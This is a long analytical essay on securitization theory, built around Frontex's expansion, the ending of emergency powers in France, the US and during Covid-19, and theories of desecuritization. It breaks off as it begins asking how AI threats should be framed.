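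*Securitization and Risk at the EU Border*, a 2009 article by Andrew Neal, traces the origins of Frontex through official documents, from the emergency meeting of September 2001 to the agency's founding regulation. Neal checked whether the language of urgency and exception survived from one document to the next, and found that it mostly did not. In the first weeks, ministers linked terrorism, migration and borders, but Frontex was eventually set up to coordinate national border guards, train them and analyse risks. Neal concluded that the agency owed more to risk management, in which officials treat migration as a lasting problem to watch and plan for, than to emergency politics.

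The dates support him, since three years is slow for an emergency measure. The draft was already under negotiation when bombs killed 191 people on trains in Madrid in March 2004, so the attack cannot have inspired it. If leaders had succeeded in presenting Europe's borders as a matter of survival, they would also probably have got the corps of border guards.

A possible weakness is that Neal relied on documents drafted by committees, which can make almost anything sound calm. The register of wells in the invented water shortage would also look harmless on paper, so someone has to look at an agency's work to know what it does to people.

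In her 2010 article *EU border security and migration into the European Union*, Sarah Léonard set aside speeches and asked which of Frontex's activities were "securitizing practices". An activity could qualify if states had traditionally used it against recognized security problems, such as an invasion or drug trafficking, or if it was extraordinary, meaning that governments had not previously applied it to asylum and migration. She examined the agency's main tasks using its founding law, its reports and other accounts of its work.

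Léonard found that all of them qualified. In 2006, for example, Frontex coordinated patrols by ships and aircraft from several countries to intercept people travelling by boat from West Africa to the Canary Islands. More than 31,000 people reached the islands that year. Navies use similar patrols against smugglers. But she did not think Frontex was driving the process by itself, because national governments controlled it. Representatives of their border services fill most of the seats on its management board.

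The test is not very demanding, since every activity passes it and almost anything new could meet the second criterion. It would have helped to run the same test on an agency that nobody suspects of securitization, such as the fisheries inspection agency, which also uses patrol boats.

Neal and Léonard agree on nearly all the facts about Frontex, but they seem to disagree about whether it belongs to the securitization of migration because they looked for different things. Neal looked for urgency and exception and found little, while Léonard looked for police and military methods and found a good deal. In its first ten years, Frontex roughly matched the Paris School's account, and fit it better than the one in the 1998 Copenhagen book, because ordinary legislation had created the agency, its documents were dull, and it used patrol ships.

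### Four laws

The EU has rewritten Frontex's powers several times. Each law added to the one before.

| Law | Who does the work | Equipment | Main powers and limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | A small office; member states lend border guards | Member states lend it | Coordinates joint operations, analyses risk, trains guards, helps with joint deportation flights |
| 2011 | Member states must supply the guards they have promised | Frontex may buy or lease its own, alone or with a state | Some use of personal data; a fundamental rights officer; the director must suspend or end operations if serious or persistent abuses occur |
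| 2016 | A reserve of at least 1,500 national officers for emergencies | A larger pool for rapid use | Checks states for weak borders; a bigger role in deportations; the Council can order action if a state's failure endangers the whole area |
| 2019 | A standing corps of up to 10,000 by 2027, some of whom Frontex employs | Its own ships, aircraft and vehicles, with €2.2 billion earmarked in the Commission's plan | Its own officers can check documents, refuse entry and carry guns if the host state agrees |

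The first two laws, and a 2007 law that created rapid deployment teams, came before the large arrivals of 2015. Frontex first sent these teams to Greece in late 2010. By 2014 the agency had about 300 staff and close to €100 million a year. It was already allowed to own equipment but had bought very little. The agency had grown steadily, and few people outside the field had noticed.

In 2015 more than a million people crossed the Mediterranean to Europe, many of them fleeing the war in Syria. The Commission proposed a new law on Frontex that December, and it was in force by the following October, which is very quick for the EU. Frontex's staff more than doubled between 2015 and 2019, to about 750. The 2016 law also let the Council decide that a country's border needed outside help the country had not asked for, which broke with an old principle. The Council has never used this power, perhaps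 because a government that didn't want Frontex could make its work impossible.

Some leaders clearly presented migration as a threat to survival. In September 2015 Viktor Orbán's government in Hungary declared a "state of crisis due to mass immigration", fenced the border with Serbia and made crossing the fence a crime. It renewed the state of crisis for years, even when only a few dozen people a year were applying for asylum there. Hungary in 2015 is a very good example of the Copenhagen School's theory, with a nation presented as threatened, an urgent deadline, a willing parliament and special powers.

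At the EU level, by contrast, Jean-Claude Juncker, then president of the Commission, told the European Parliament in the same month that helping refugees was first of all a matter of humanity. In the same speech he asked for a much stronger Frontex. He did not need to call refugees an existential threat, because nearly everyone already agreed that the EU had lost control of its borders. His proposal was not new either, since officials had been discussing a European border guard since 2002. The arrivals of 2015 explain why governments acted so quickly, and officials' existing plans largely explain what they did.

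The standing corps is a clearer example of growth without an emergency. The Commission proposed it in September 2018, when irregular crossings were at their lowest level in five years. According to EUbusiness, the Commission argued that 10,000 staff "with executive powers and their own equipment" would let the EU intervene wherever it had to, including outside its own territory. The Commission also said it was responding to citizens' worries about safety and to a request from national leaders.

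Those leaders were less keen on the details. *Proposed Frontex reform and its impact*, a paper from the Finnish Institute of International Affairs (FIIA), correctly predicted resistance over the cost, the burden on national border services and the smaller role for the Council. The Commission had wanted all 10,000 officers by 2020, but governments put this off until 2027. The European Parliament's *European Border and Coast Guard* records that MEPs then approved a version of the law that ministers had already accepted. *Frontex will be strengthened to help EU tackle migration*, from the French Embassy in the UK, explains that the corps combines Frontex's own staff with officers whom member states lend for long or short periods, and that its deployments were to start in January 2021. This was ordinary politics, with haggling, delay and compromise.

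### Money and border crossings

If governments had simply been responding to arrivals, Frontex's budget should have risen and fallen with them.

| Year | Frontex budget, € million (rounded) | Irregular border crossings detected (rounded) |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 90 | 104,000 |
| 2011 | 120 | 141,000 |
| 2012 | 90 | 72,000 |
| 2013 | 90 | 107,000 |
| 2014 | 100 | 283,000 |
| 2015 | 140 | 1,822,000 |
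| 2016 | 230 | 511,000 |
| 2017 | 280 | 205,000 |
| 2018 | 290 | 150,000 |
| 2019 | 330 | 142,000 |
| 2020 | 360 | 125,000 |
| 2021 | 540 | 200,000 |
| 2022 | 690 | 330,000 |
| 2023 | 850 | 380,000 |
| 2024 | 920 | 239,000 |
| 2025 | 1,100 | 178,000 |

The right-hand column shows the number of crossings, not people. Many people who walked through the Balkans in 2015 entered the EU twice, first in Greece and then in Hungary or Croatia, so the 1.8 million crossings probably involved about a million people. The count also depends on how many officers are watching the border.

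In the early 2010s Frontex's budget followed events. It rose in 2011, when uprisings in North Africa sent tens of thousands of people to Italy, and fell the next year. It has not fallen since. Between 2015 and 2020 detected crossings dropped by 93%, while the budget grew about two and a half times. Crossings then tripled by 2023, and the budget more than doubled. Over the next two years crossings fell by more than half, but the budget kept rising. Frontex had about €80 for each detected crossing in 2015 and about €6,000 in 2025.

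Frontex's funding may have helped a little, but its supporters can't credit it with the biggest fall in crossings. Arrivals in Greece collapsed in the spring of 2016, after Balkan countries closed their borders and Turkey agreed to take people back. The new Frontex law did not take effect until that October.

The table doesn't prove that Frontex was inflating a threat, either. The EU plans its spending seven years at a time, and the 2019 law committed it to hiring officers every year until 2027. Once governments had made that decision, the money arrived on schedule whatever happened at the border. The Paris School would rightly call this routine, but the EU pays farm subsidies on schedule too. Budget increases in quiet years count against the idea that each increase needs a new alarm, but they don't show that anything specific to security is responsible.

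It is also unclear whether Frontex itself asked to grow. In June 2021 the European Court of Auditors, which checks EU spending, found that Frontex had not helped member states effectively enough and doubted that it could handle its new role. The Brussels Times' *EU border control* (2026) reports that politicians had decided on the expansion without assessing its likely impact, and that Frontex apparently did not use the extra money to recruit more people. Magnus Brunner, the EU migration commissioner, said the member states had requested the growth. An agency that can't spend the money it has is a poor example of a bureaucracy seeking a bigger budget, though the Commission, which drafts EU laws, may have had its own ambitions.

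### Pushbacks, and who could stop them

From 2020, journalists reported that Greek coastguards were forcing migrants' boats back towards Turkey while Frontex ships and aircraft were nearby. These "pushbacks" break the law because they deny people the chance to ask for asylum. They are also the closest thing in this case to what the Copenhagen School calls an extraordinary measure. But nobody made a speech claiming the right to carry them out, and the Greek government has consistently denied that they happened.

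In July 2021, a European Parliament investigative group reported that it had found no conclusive evidence of Frontex carrying out pushbacks itself, but that the agency had known about abuses and failed to act. The EU's anti-fraud office, OLAF, went further in a report finished in February 2022. It found that Frontex managers had kept reports of possible abuses from the agency's own fundamental rights officer, and had moved a surveillance plane away from the Aegean at least partly so that its crew would not witness incidents there. It also found that Frontex had helped pay for some of the Greek boats involved.

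Fabrice Leggeri, the director, resigned that April. He complained that others had quietly changed the agency's mandate from guarding borders to monitoring human rights. Two years later he won a seat in the European Parliament for the National Rally, a French far-right party. This suggests that he believed in what he was doing and was not simply trying to enlarge his agency, which fits Bigo's argument about habitus better than the one about budgets.

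In October 2022 the European Parliament refused to approve Frontex's accounts for 2020. The refusal embarrassed the agency but did not directly affect its funding, as the table shows.

Courts were slow to act on complaints against Frontex. A Syrian family sued the agency after it helped Greece fly them to Turkey in 2016, although they had asked for asylum. In 2023 the EU's General Court rejected their claim, reasoning that Greece alone had decided to return them. Another Syrian, Alaa Hamoudi, said that Greek officers had set him adrift in 2020 while a Frontex plane flew overhead. The General Court dismissed his case too, because he couldn't prove it. On 18 December 2025 the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, overturned both decisions and sent the cases back. Frontex could no longer leave all responsibility for a joint return to the member state, and someone in Hamoudi's position no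 longer needed conclusive proof of something that only officials could have recorded.

In one instance, a court ruling led Frontex to suspend its operations in Hungary. The Court of Justice found in December 2020 that Hungary was unlawfully removing migrants to a strip of land by the Serbian border, and the suspension followed in January 2021. Frontex stayed in Greece, even though its own fundamental rights officer later advised it to withdraw. In January 2025 the European Court of Human Rights found that Greece had systematically pushed people back across its land border with Turkey.

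Without these checks, Leggeri would probably have kept his job, and Frontex would have fewer human rights monitors. But they changed the agency's behavior much more than its size, just as French courts had made the detention of migrants more lawful without making it less common. The system also remains flawed because, as The Brussels Times explains, Frontex's monitors must report suspected abuses to the national authorities, which may be the ones committing them.

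### The plan for 30,000 officers

In July 2024 Ursula von der Leyen, Juncker's successor, promised to triple the standing corps to 30,000. Far-right parties had gained seats in the European elections a few weeks earlier, and she needed the new Parliament's votes for a second term. Agence Europe's *EU visa policy, returns between third countries* shows that the Commission had also scheduled the new law well in advance, for the third quarter of 2026, and consulted the public first.

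In July 2026, tens of thousands of people crossed from Morocco into Ceuta, a Spanish city on the North African coast. The city's president estimated that 60,000 had entered and at least 34 had died, according to CBS News' *Spain sends over 25,000 migrants in Ceuta back to Morocco* (2026). Walsroder Zeitung's *Frontex-Reform* (2026) puts the number of entries at 70,000 and says the 30 Frontex officers in the city could do little. Most of those who crossed had gone back by early August, when von der Leyen called for "united action" on borders, as The Citizen's *EU chief urges 'united action' on borders after Ceuta migrant rush* (2026) reported.

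The promise of 30,000 officers was already two years old that summer, but someone who began studying the case then could easily conclude that a shock and a speech had produced the plan. *New action plan for more Frontex and "crisis response"* (Monroy, 2026) describes a September action plan in which the Commission did cite the Ceuta crossings as one of its reasons, while its own announcement pointed to the lowest number of irregular crossings since 2021.

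The Commission made its formal proposal on 27 October. InfoEUROPA's *La Comisión propone reforzar Frontex para una mayor protección de las fronteras* (2026) summarizes the reasoning: irregular crossings had more than halved in two years, but a changing security environment called for a stronger response. This reasoning would justify a bigger Frontex whether crossings rose or fell. That looks bad, but it is partly defensible, because cities don't decide how many firefighters they need by counting last month's fires, and the estimate for Ceuta equals about a third of all the crossings that Frontex detected in 2025. The argument's weak point is that the Commission's figures on falling crossings don't show whether more officers would have helped.

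The tripling is also smaller than it sounds. The Brussels Times' *EU proposes major Frontex overhaul with bigger force, expanded powers* (2026) reports that 17,000 of the 30,000 would belong to a new reserve and would work for member states as national border guards until Frontex needed them. The other 13,000 compare with the 10,000 that the EU already plans to have by 2027. The corps had around 7,000 at the start of 2026, according to *Frontex takes command* (2026).

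| | Under the 2019 law | Under the October 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Standing corps | Up to 10,000 by 2027 | 30,000 in stages, including a reserve of 17,000 |
| Money | Almost €6 billion currently allocated | €11.8 billion for 2028–2034 |
| Returns | From EU and associated states | Also from one non-EU country to another, if there is an agreement |
| Emergencies | A reserve for rapid reaction | A force that can deploy within 24 hours at a member state's request |
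| Social media | The Commission says Frontex may already monitor public posts | A dedicated centre, which could also ask national authorities to order illegal content removed |

None of this is law yet. The European Parliament and the member states in the Council of the EU have to agree on a text, and they can change all of it, as they did with the previous proposal's deadline. The Council's *Justice and Home Affairs Council (Home Affairs)* (2026), which summarizes the home affairs ministers' meeting on 3 December, mentions visas for Russians and a scheme for sharing the burden of asylum in 2027, but not Frontex. On 1 October, ministers gave final approval to a related law on returning people who have no right to stay, according to the Council's *Council adopts new rules on return* (2026).

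The opposition is mostly about rights. Euronews' *Planned overhaul of Frontex sparks backlash in Brussels* (2026) reports warnings about surveillance and about deportations beyond the EU's borders. Tineke Strik, a Green MEP, accused the Commission of pandering to the far right. It is also unclear who would be responsible for a deportation between two countries outside the EU. Brunner said the agreement with the country concerned would settle this, but that is not very reassuring, because the Syrian family waited nine years for a court to decide who had deported them.

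Brunner presented the plan by saying that security is the basis for everything in the EU, including democracy and freedom. This is very close to Wæver's account of what people claim when they invoke security. But Brunner was introducing a bill after a public consultation, not asking to escape any rules. The bill will now go through the usual negotiations, and the Copenhagen School contrasts this kind of procedure with security.

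Social media monitoring is the clearest example of what the speeches leave out. Monroy reports that Frontex began analysing the internet years ago on its own initiative, disregarded data protection rules, and gave up the project only after the EU's data protection supervisor reviewed it. The Commission now blames the Ceuta crossings partly on online disinformation and wants to give Frontex a centre to monitor it. The crossings can't explain why Frontex first wanted to do this work, but they may help explain why the Commission thinks governments will now agree to it.

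## Can a security issue return to ordinary politics?

Frontex's budget has not fallen since 2012, even in years when far fewer people crossed the border, so migration in Europe seems to have become a security issue and remained one. The Copenhagen School would prefer such issues to be desecuritized, meaning returned to ordinary politics. In the invented water shortage, the November rain seemed to desecuritize the issue. But the army might still have its list of wells, and voters in the capital might still distrust the southern farmers. It isn't obvious how much of this has to end before the issue counts as ordinary again.

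### Why it is hard to say that a threat is over

Suppose the prime minister goes back on television in December and says the southern farmers are not a threat to the capital. Some viewers will wonder why she had to say so. Hansen describes this problem in *Reconstructing desecuritisation*. A leader can securitize an issue by declaring a threat, but can't undo this by declaring the threat gone, because the denial still leads people to judge the farmers by how dangerous they are.

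In Wæver's usage, "security" means that there is a threat and a response to it, while "insecurity" means that there is a threat and no response. Someone who announces that the country is now secure is therefore still talking about the threat. When a problem has left security politics, people no longer discuss it in terms of security or insecurity.

This is right about reassurance but too pessimistic about declarations. On 5 May 2023 Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, the head of the World Health Organization, declared that Covid-19 was over as a global health emergency but not as a global health threat. He ended the special handling without claiming that the danger had gone. If security lies in how people handle a threat, as Wæver holds, a statement like that should count as desecuritization. Floyd, who treats ending a securitization as a duty, also wants it announced publicly.

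In a 2000 essay, Wæver gave three options for people who want less security politics. They can avoid speaking of an issue in security terms, as the prime minister could have done by talking only about pipes and prices. If it is too late for that, they can respond in a way that doesn't alarm the other side and start a spiral. Once she had called in the army, she could have kept the soldiers at the reservoirs and off the farms, so that no farmer felt a need to buy a gun. Or they can move the issue back into ordinary politics, as she could eventually do by handing back the wells.

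Avoiding the language of security is the easiest option, but it can be hard to tell whether anything has changed beyond more polite wording. Hansen gives the example of politicians who say that immigrants would be better helped in their own countries. They no longer talk about threats, but border controls may be as harsh as before. A researcher who only counted alarming speeches could wrongly conclude that immigration had returned to ordinary politics.

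### Détente and Ostpolitik

Wæver developed the idea of desecuritization from détente, the easing of tension between the Western and Soviet blocs that began in the 1960s. West Germany's part in it was Ostpolitik ("eastern policy").

When East Germany built the Berlin Wall in August 1961, West Germany already refused to recognize it as a state and generally broke off relations with other countries that did. This hadn't brought down the East German government, and had probably helped it. Its leaders could say with some justification that the West wanted to abolish their state, and could then treat a visiting cousin or a West German newspaper as part of the attack. In July 1963 Egon Bahr, an adviser to West Berlin's mayor, Willy Brandt, proposed "change through rapprochement". Brandt later explained the policy as "stabilizing the status quo in order to overcome the status quo", a phrase that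 Wæver quotes.

A government that fears for its existence will treat almost any contact with its enemy as dangerous. If the enemy accepts its borders, the government loses some of its excuses for treating contact that way. It may then allow things it would once have blocked, and over time those things may change the country in ways its leaders didn't intend.

Brandt became chancellor in October 1969. The next year West Germany signed treaties with the Soviet Union and Poland in which it renounced force and accepted the existing borders, including the loss of Germany's former eastern territories. In January 1971 telephone lines between the two halves of Berlin reopened after almost 19 years. The policy was controversial at home, and in April 1972 the opposition came within two votes of removing Brandt. That December the two German states signed a treaty normalizing their relations. In 1975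 the United States, the Soviet Union and 33 other countries signed the Helsinki Final Act. The Soviet side got a declaration that Europe's borders were inviolable, and the West got commitments on human rights, family visits and the exchange of information.

Wæver reads much of this diplomacy as bargaining over the limits of security. The two sides argued about which contacts were normal and which were interference that an Eastern government could meet with special powers. "Human rights" became the name for one part of this argument. Egbert Jahn, a German peace researcher whom Wæver cites, described the aim as turning threats into challenges, which a government can meet by ordinary political or economic means. Wæver calls the result "negotiated desecuritization". He thinks it softened Eastern societies enough that the call to order could fail in 1989, although it didn't directly cause the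 collapse.

Some evidence supports that. Dissidents such as the members of Charter 77 in Czechoslovakia quoted the Helsinki commitments back at their own government. But the government jailed several of them, including the future president Václav Havel. In East Germany, the Stasi roughly doubled its staff between 1970 and 1989, hiring many more people to watch the growing number of Western visitors. Relations between the two German states became more ordinary, but the East German state treated its own citizens, if anything, more as a security matter. Wæver says too little about this.

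The policy also favoured whoever was in power, because it aimed to reassure rulers and had little to offer their opponents during a crackdown. Hansen notes that in the 1980s Wæver thought the East–West conflict could be managed but not solved, and advised governments against directly supporting opposition movements on the other side. In December 1981 Poland's government declared martial law and interned thousands of members of Solidarity, the independent trade union. Brandt's successor, Helmut Schmidt, was visiting East Germany that weekend and did not cut his trip short.

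### Where issues go when they leave

Hansen sorted the published case studies into four forms of desecuritization. One is "change through stabilization", as in détente, when the conflict stays in the background but both sides stop treating every contact as part of it. The conflict can therefore flare up again, as Cold War tensions did after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979.

In what she calls replacement, one issue leaves security politics while another enters. Her main example is Turkey, which threatened Syria with war in 1998 for sheltering the Kurdish militant leader Abdullah Öcalan. A study by Bülent Aras and Rabia Karakaya Polat found that a decade later Turkey no longer treated its relations with Syria and Iran as a security matter, but was starting to treat northern Iraq as one. In 2009 Turkey and Syria dropped visas for each other's citizens. Two years later Syria's civil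 war began, and relations collapsed again.

Rearticulation means dealing with the grievance itself, so that no conflict is left in the background. Mikhail Gorbachev tried this in a 1987 speech in Murmansk, where he proposed that Arctic countries cooperate on matters such as science and the environment, which the Soviet Union had treated as national security questions.

Hansen's remaining form is silencing, in which an issue or a group drops out of view. After the civil war in Sierra Leone ended in 2002, aid programmes paid for former fighters to return to civilian life, partly because officials feared that these men might start the war again. Many women had fought too, but Megan MacKenzie found that officials and aid agencies classed them as abductees, camp followers or "sex slaves" rather than as a threat, and so they got much less of the money.

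That case is a good argument against assuming that less security is always better, but it is a strange example of a return to ordinary politics. It would be clearer to say that the women left security politics without getting a public debate about what they were owed. Hansen thinks it might be best to keep the word "desecuritization" for issues that move into public debate, and warns that if it covers everything people don't treat as a security matter, it applies to nearly everything.

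Suppressing discussion of an issue can also cause trouble later. Hansen points to Yugoslavia, whose communist government suppressed discussion of the massacres that Serbian and Croatian forces had committed during the Second World War. In the late 1980s, politicians revived those memories to rally people against their neighbours. *Critical Security History*, an article about how societies remember past dangers, gives a later example from the same region. In May 2018, more than 22 years after the war in Bosnia ended, the international official overseeing the peace warned the UN Security Council that some politicians were talking about renewed conflict.

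### Minorities and the argument about impossibility

Some scholars doubt that certain issues can ever return to ordinary politics. Roe made this argument about national minorities, such as the Hungarians of Slovakia and Romania, in *Securitization and minority rights* (2004).

Roe began from Huysmans's suggestion that people could break up a threatening group by looking at its members as individuals. A migrant may also be a nurse and a football supporter, and the more her neighbours see of this, the harder it becomes for them to fear "the migrants". Roe accepted that this might work for migrants, but a national minority usually wants to remain a group. Hungarians in Slovakia, for example, want schools that teach in Hungarian to keep their community distinct. A government that saw them only as individuals would take away the community they want to protect. But the majority may see the schools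 as a danger to its own nation. Roe concluded that desecuritization may be "logically impossible" in certain cases, and that governments should settle for managing the problem.

Matti Jutila argued that it is always logically possible to return minority rights to ordinary politics, though it might sometimes be practically impossible. As Galbreath and McEvoy (2012) explain in *European Organizations and Minority Rights in Europe*, he thinks the minority can remain a group, but each side has to change the story it tells about who belongs to the country. People would then no longer think that somebody must be either Hungarian or Slovak.

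Jutila seems right about the logic, because a group can want to stay distinct without believing that anyone is trying to destroy it. The border between Denmark and Germany shows that this can happen in practice. The two sides fought over the region in 1848–50 and 1864, and a referendum in 1920 divided it, leaving each country with a minority from the other. In 1955 both governments issued declarations on minority rights. The German one said that anyone could identify as Danish and that officials could not check or dispute it. Germany also exempted the Danish minority's party from the 5% threshold for seats in Schleswig-Holstein's parliament, and the party helped govern the state from 2012 to 2017. The minorities kept their own schools, and hardly anyone thinks of them as a threat.

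Hansen uses this as her example of a conflict that people actually resolved, but the process was less straightforward than her summary suggests. The issue left security politics after 1920, came back, and then left again. Germany occupied Denmark in 1940, and after the war Danish courts convicted around 3,000 members of the German minority, mostly for helping the occupiers.

Roe's caution fits Hungary and Slovakia better. In 2010 Hungary offered citizenship to ethnic Hungarians abroad, and Slovakia responded by taking citizenship away from people who acquired another. Both countries had been in the European Union for six years and had accepted its demands on the treatment of minorities to join.

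Outside bodies that handle disputes over national minorities may help keep those disputes security issues. In 1992 the organization now called the OSCE, a security forum with members across Europe, Central Asia and North America, created a High Commissioner on National Minorities to calm tensions before they became conflicts. Kemp (2022), in *Politics and National Minorities*, reports the complaint that this mandate creates "security drama" because it treats minorities as a matter of war and peace from the start. Kemp, who once worked for the High Commissioner, answers that the office has a long record of preventing conflict and has desecuritized the issues it handled. Galbreath and McEvoy are more critical, arguing that European organizations mostly wanted stability, so they protected minorities but gave them little power, which helped keep minorities looking like a security problem. The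 disagreement is hard to settle because, when no conflict breaks out, it is difficult to tell whether the High Commissioner prevented one.

### New enemies for old, and both moves at once

Andreas Behnke makes a broader objection in *No way out* (2006), where he argues that security has a central role in making politics possible at all. He follows Schmitt in thinking that a political community needs an enemy, so when one threat fades, people will replace it with "more powerful and stirring imageries" (quoted by Hansen). On this view, the Turkish case is the normal one.

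In its loose form, Behnke's claim is nearly impossible to refute, because someone in any sizable country is always warning about something. The shrinking of Western armies and intelligence agencies after the Cold War counts against a stricter version, in which the new threats are about as large as the old ones. The Danish and German minorities are another counterexample, since they didn't look for a new enemy after making peace with the old one. Behnke treats the pattern as necessary, but these cases suggest it is only common.

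Another problem is that people often securitize and desecuritize at the same time. Austin and Beaulieu-Brossard (2017), in *(De)securitisation dilemmas*, argue that researchers have missed this because they treat the two as opposites. President Obama did both in his August 2015 speech defending the nuclear agreement with Iran. He presented the Iranian government as one the United States could bargain with by portraying the country's hardliners, who chanted "Death to America", as more threatening. He said the hardliners were the people most opposed to the deal, and warned that rejecting it would lead to war.

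Austin and Beaulieu-Brossard think a conflict can become more violent when a leader separates the reasonable people from the dangerous ones, because force against the dangerous ones may then be easier to defend. That is plausible, but the opposite can also be true, because a leader who calls nobody dangerous may look naive and lose the vote. In *When securitisation fails and succeeds at the same time*, Dieudonné (2024) found that supporters and opponents of the Iran nuclear agreement used the same language about the Iranian threat. This probably helped Obama get the deal past Congress, but it also meant he never challenged the idea that Iran was an enemy. His successor withdrew from the agreement in 2018, and American bombers struck Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025.

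### What keeps emergency measures in place

Governments sometimes lift security measures, as the US government did in 2026 with its controls on two AI models. When they don't, the reasons can be fairly ordinary and have little to do with a need for enemies.

One reason officials keep emergency measures too long is that voters blame them unevenly for their mistakes. Suppose the prime minister's decree lowers the chance that the capital will run dry next year from 2% to 1%. If she lifts it and the water runs out, everyone will blame her, even though the decree would have had only a 50% chance of preventing it. If she keeps it and the water doesn't run out, the farmers suffer, and nobody can prove that the decree was unnecessary. So she may well keep a decree that does more harm than good, even if she is honest and doesn't want more power.

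On 14 July 2016 François Hollande, the French president, said that the state of emergency in force since the Paris attacks would end on 26 July. That evening a man drove a lorry into a crowd in Nice, killing 86 people. Before dawn Hollande announced that he would extend the emergency. It had not prevented the attack, so the attack was, if anything, evidence that the emergency did little, but no president would have wanted to argue that the next morning.

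Secrecy also helps keep security measures in place, because people can't campaign against something they don't know about. For years the US National Security Agency secretly collected records of most Americans' phone calls. In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor, told journalists about the programme. The following January an official oversight board reported that it could not find one terrorism investigation in which the programme had made a concrete difference to the outcome. Congress voted to end the bulk collection in June 2015, two years after the public learned of it. Hansen expected something like this, arguing that when somebody exposes a routine, the responsible politicians have to either defend it or restrict it.

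Databases can also outlast the reason for creating them. In 2020 Singapore's government said it would use its Covid-19 tracing system only to trace infections. In January 2021 it admitted that the police could demand the data and had already done so in a murder case. After complaints, parliament limited police use to serious crimes. The government later shut the system down and said it had deleted the data, apart from the records in that murder case. A state can therefore get rid of such data, but in this case officials had found another use for it within a year.

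Finally, a government can end an emergency by writing its powers into ordinary law, which is what France did.

### France after the Paris attacks

On the night of 13 November 2015, gunmen and suicide bombers killed 130 people in and around Paris, and President Hollande declared a state of emergency under a law from the Algerian War. Parliament extended it six times. Police carried out more than 4,000 searches without a judge's permission and confined hundreds of people to their homes. Most of these measures targeted suspected Islamists, but officials also put 24 climate activists under house arrest before the Paris climate conference that December.

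France's state of emergency ended on 1 November 2017, two days after President Emmanuel Macron signed a law that kept milder versions of several of its powers.

| | Under the emergency | Under the 2017 law |
|---|---|---|
| Confinement | House arrest for up to 12 hours a day | An order to stay within an area no smaller than one's town, for at most a year |
| Searches of homes | No judge needed | A judge must approve first |
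| Purpose | Any serious threat to public order | Preventing terrorism |
| Closures | Meeting places of many kinds | Places of worship linked to terrorism |
| Expiry | Within months, unless parliament renewed it | The end of 2020 at first; permanent since 2021 |

Whether this was desecuritization depends on which theory one uses. By the 1998 book's standard it was, because the government returned to normal law and France withdrew the notice that it was departing from the European Convention on Human Rights. A follower of Bigo would say that the emergency had become permanent. That description leaves out the fall in police searches of this kind, from several thousand during the emergency to roughly a hundred a year, which suggests that requiring a judge's approval made a large difference. The 1998 standard leaves out that powers parliament once had to renew every few months no longer need renewing,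 and that people who have not been charged with a crime can still be required to report to the police every day.

France had also ended an emergency without keeping the powers that came with it. In November 2005 the government declared a state of emergency in response to riots in the suburbs. It ended the emergency in January 2006, about six weeks early, once the riots had stopped.

### Emergencies that presidents renew by habit

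The United States tried to solve the problem with expiry dates. In 1973 a Senate committee found that the country had been in a declared state of emergency since 1933, which gave the president special powers under some 470 provisions of law. Congress passed the National Emergencies Act in 1976. Under the act, each emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it. The act also let Congress end an emergency by a majority vote in both houses, but in 1983 the Supreme Court ruled in an immigration case that votes of this kind were unconstitutional. Since then Congress has needed either the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto to end an emergency.

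| Emergency | Declared | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Iran | 1979 | Still in force in 2025 |
| Nicaragua | 1985 | Ended in 1990, after the Sandinista government lost an election |
| South Africa | 1985 | Ended in 1991, as the government dismantled apartheid |
| Attacks of 11 September | 2001 | Still in force in 2025 |
| Border with Mexico | 2019 | Joe Biden ended it in 2021; Donald Trump declared a new one in 2025 |
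| Covid-19 | 2020 | Congress ended it in April 2023, with Biden's signature |

An expiry date only works if renewal is difficult, and here it takes a short annual notice that few people outside Washington are aware of. The table is less alarming than it looks, though, because most of these emergencies are the legal basis for sanctions on foreign governments, companies and individuals, and several ended when the targeted government changed. Calling the Iran sanctions an emergency is mostly a formality by now. The risk is that a president can use the same formality for something much larger, as Trump did to pay for his border barrier.

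### How the Covid-19 measures ended

Governments mostly gave up the pandemic powers they had taken by the spring of 2020, though many people feared at the time that they never would. England ended its last legal restrictions on daily life in February 2022, and the main temporary powers in Britain's Coronavirus Act expired the next month. China's leaders abandoned mass lockdowns in December 2022, shortly after protests in several cities.

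Denmark's handling of Covid-19 is an unusually clear case of desecuritization because the change was formal. Danish law let the government impose its strictest rules only while it classed Covid-19 as a disease critical to society. The government removed that label in September 2021, restored it in November when infections rose, and removed it again on 1 February 2022. Infections were then close to their highest level ever, but most adults had had three doses of vaccine and few patients were in intensive care, so ministers decided that the country could live with the disease.

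Some measures lasted much longer. In March 2020 the US government used a public health law to expel migrants at the Mexican border without hearing their asylum claims. Health officials tried to end the policy in April 2022, but a group of states sued and a court kept it in place. Border officers used it more than 2.5 million times before it ended in May 2023. By then Americans had long since gone back to restaurants and football matches, and hardly anyone defended the policy as protection against a virus.

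Some measures may end while others continue partly because of who they affect. Nearly everybody suffered under the lockdowns, including ministers' own voters and the businesses that fund their parties. The border expulsions fell on people who couldn't vote, and the French police powers fall on a small number of suspects. That would fit the argument about blame, because voters and businesses will complain to a leader who keeps a lockdown for too long. Other explanations are possible. Vaccines made Covid-19 much less deadly, and nothing comparable has happened to terrorism. Infections are also easier to count than plots.

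### How often issues return

Nobody knows how often a security issue becomes ordinary again. Researchers choose cases because they are interesting, and this can mislead in two opposite ways. People who study emergency powers will notice the ones that lasted forty years and may never hear of the ones that lapsed after six weeks. Research on desecuritization looks for successes such as détente, and a theory based on them will make return look easier than it is. The findings also depend on when a study ends. An article on Turkey and Syria that stopped in 2009 would have reported a success, as would one on the Danish border that stopped in 1930.

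A better method would be to list every emergency or security law that a group of countries adopted in a given year, including the dull ones, and check on them after five and twenty years. The data on Covid-19 comes close to this, because almost every government acted within the same few weeks and researchers at Oxford recorded what more than 180 of them did. Most of the measures ended within about three years. But a pandemic is an unusual threat, so this result may not apply to terrorism or migration.

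The list of US national emergencies is also fairly complete, and researchers did not select the cases for being dramatic. By 2025, presidents had declared more than 80 emergencies under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, and roughly half were still in force. Most concern sanctions, so they are weak evidence about police powers or borders.

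## Should AI be presented as an existential or national-security threat?

People who call AI dangerous often disagree about who is in danger. Some mean everyone on Earth, some mean their own country, which a rival with better AI might defeat, and others mean the patients and job applicants whom a faulty system might harm. In securitization theory, whoever or whatever is said to be threatened is the "referent object", and each choice of referent object makes a different response look sensible.

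| Framing | Who or what is in danger | Where the danger comes from | Responses that look sensible |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI as a threat to humanity | Everyone alive, and future generations | AI that people can't control, or that helps someone kill on a huge scale | An international agreement to limit or stop the most dangerous work |
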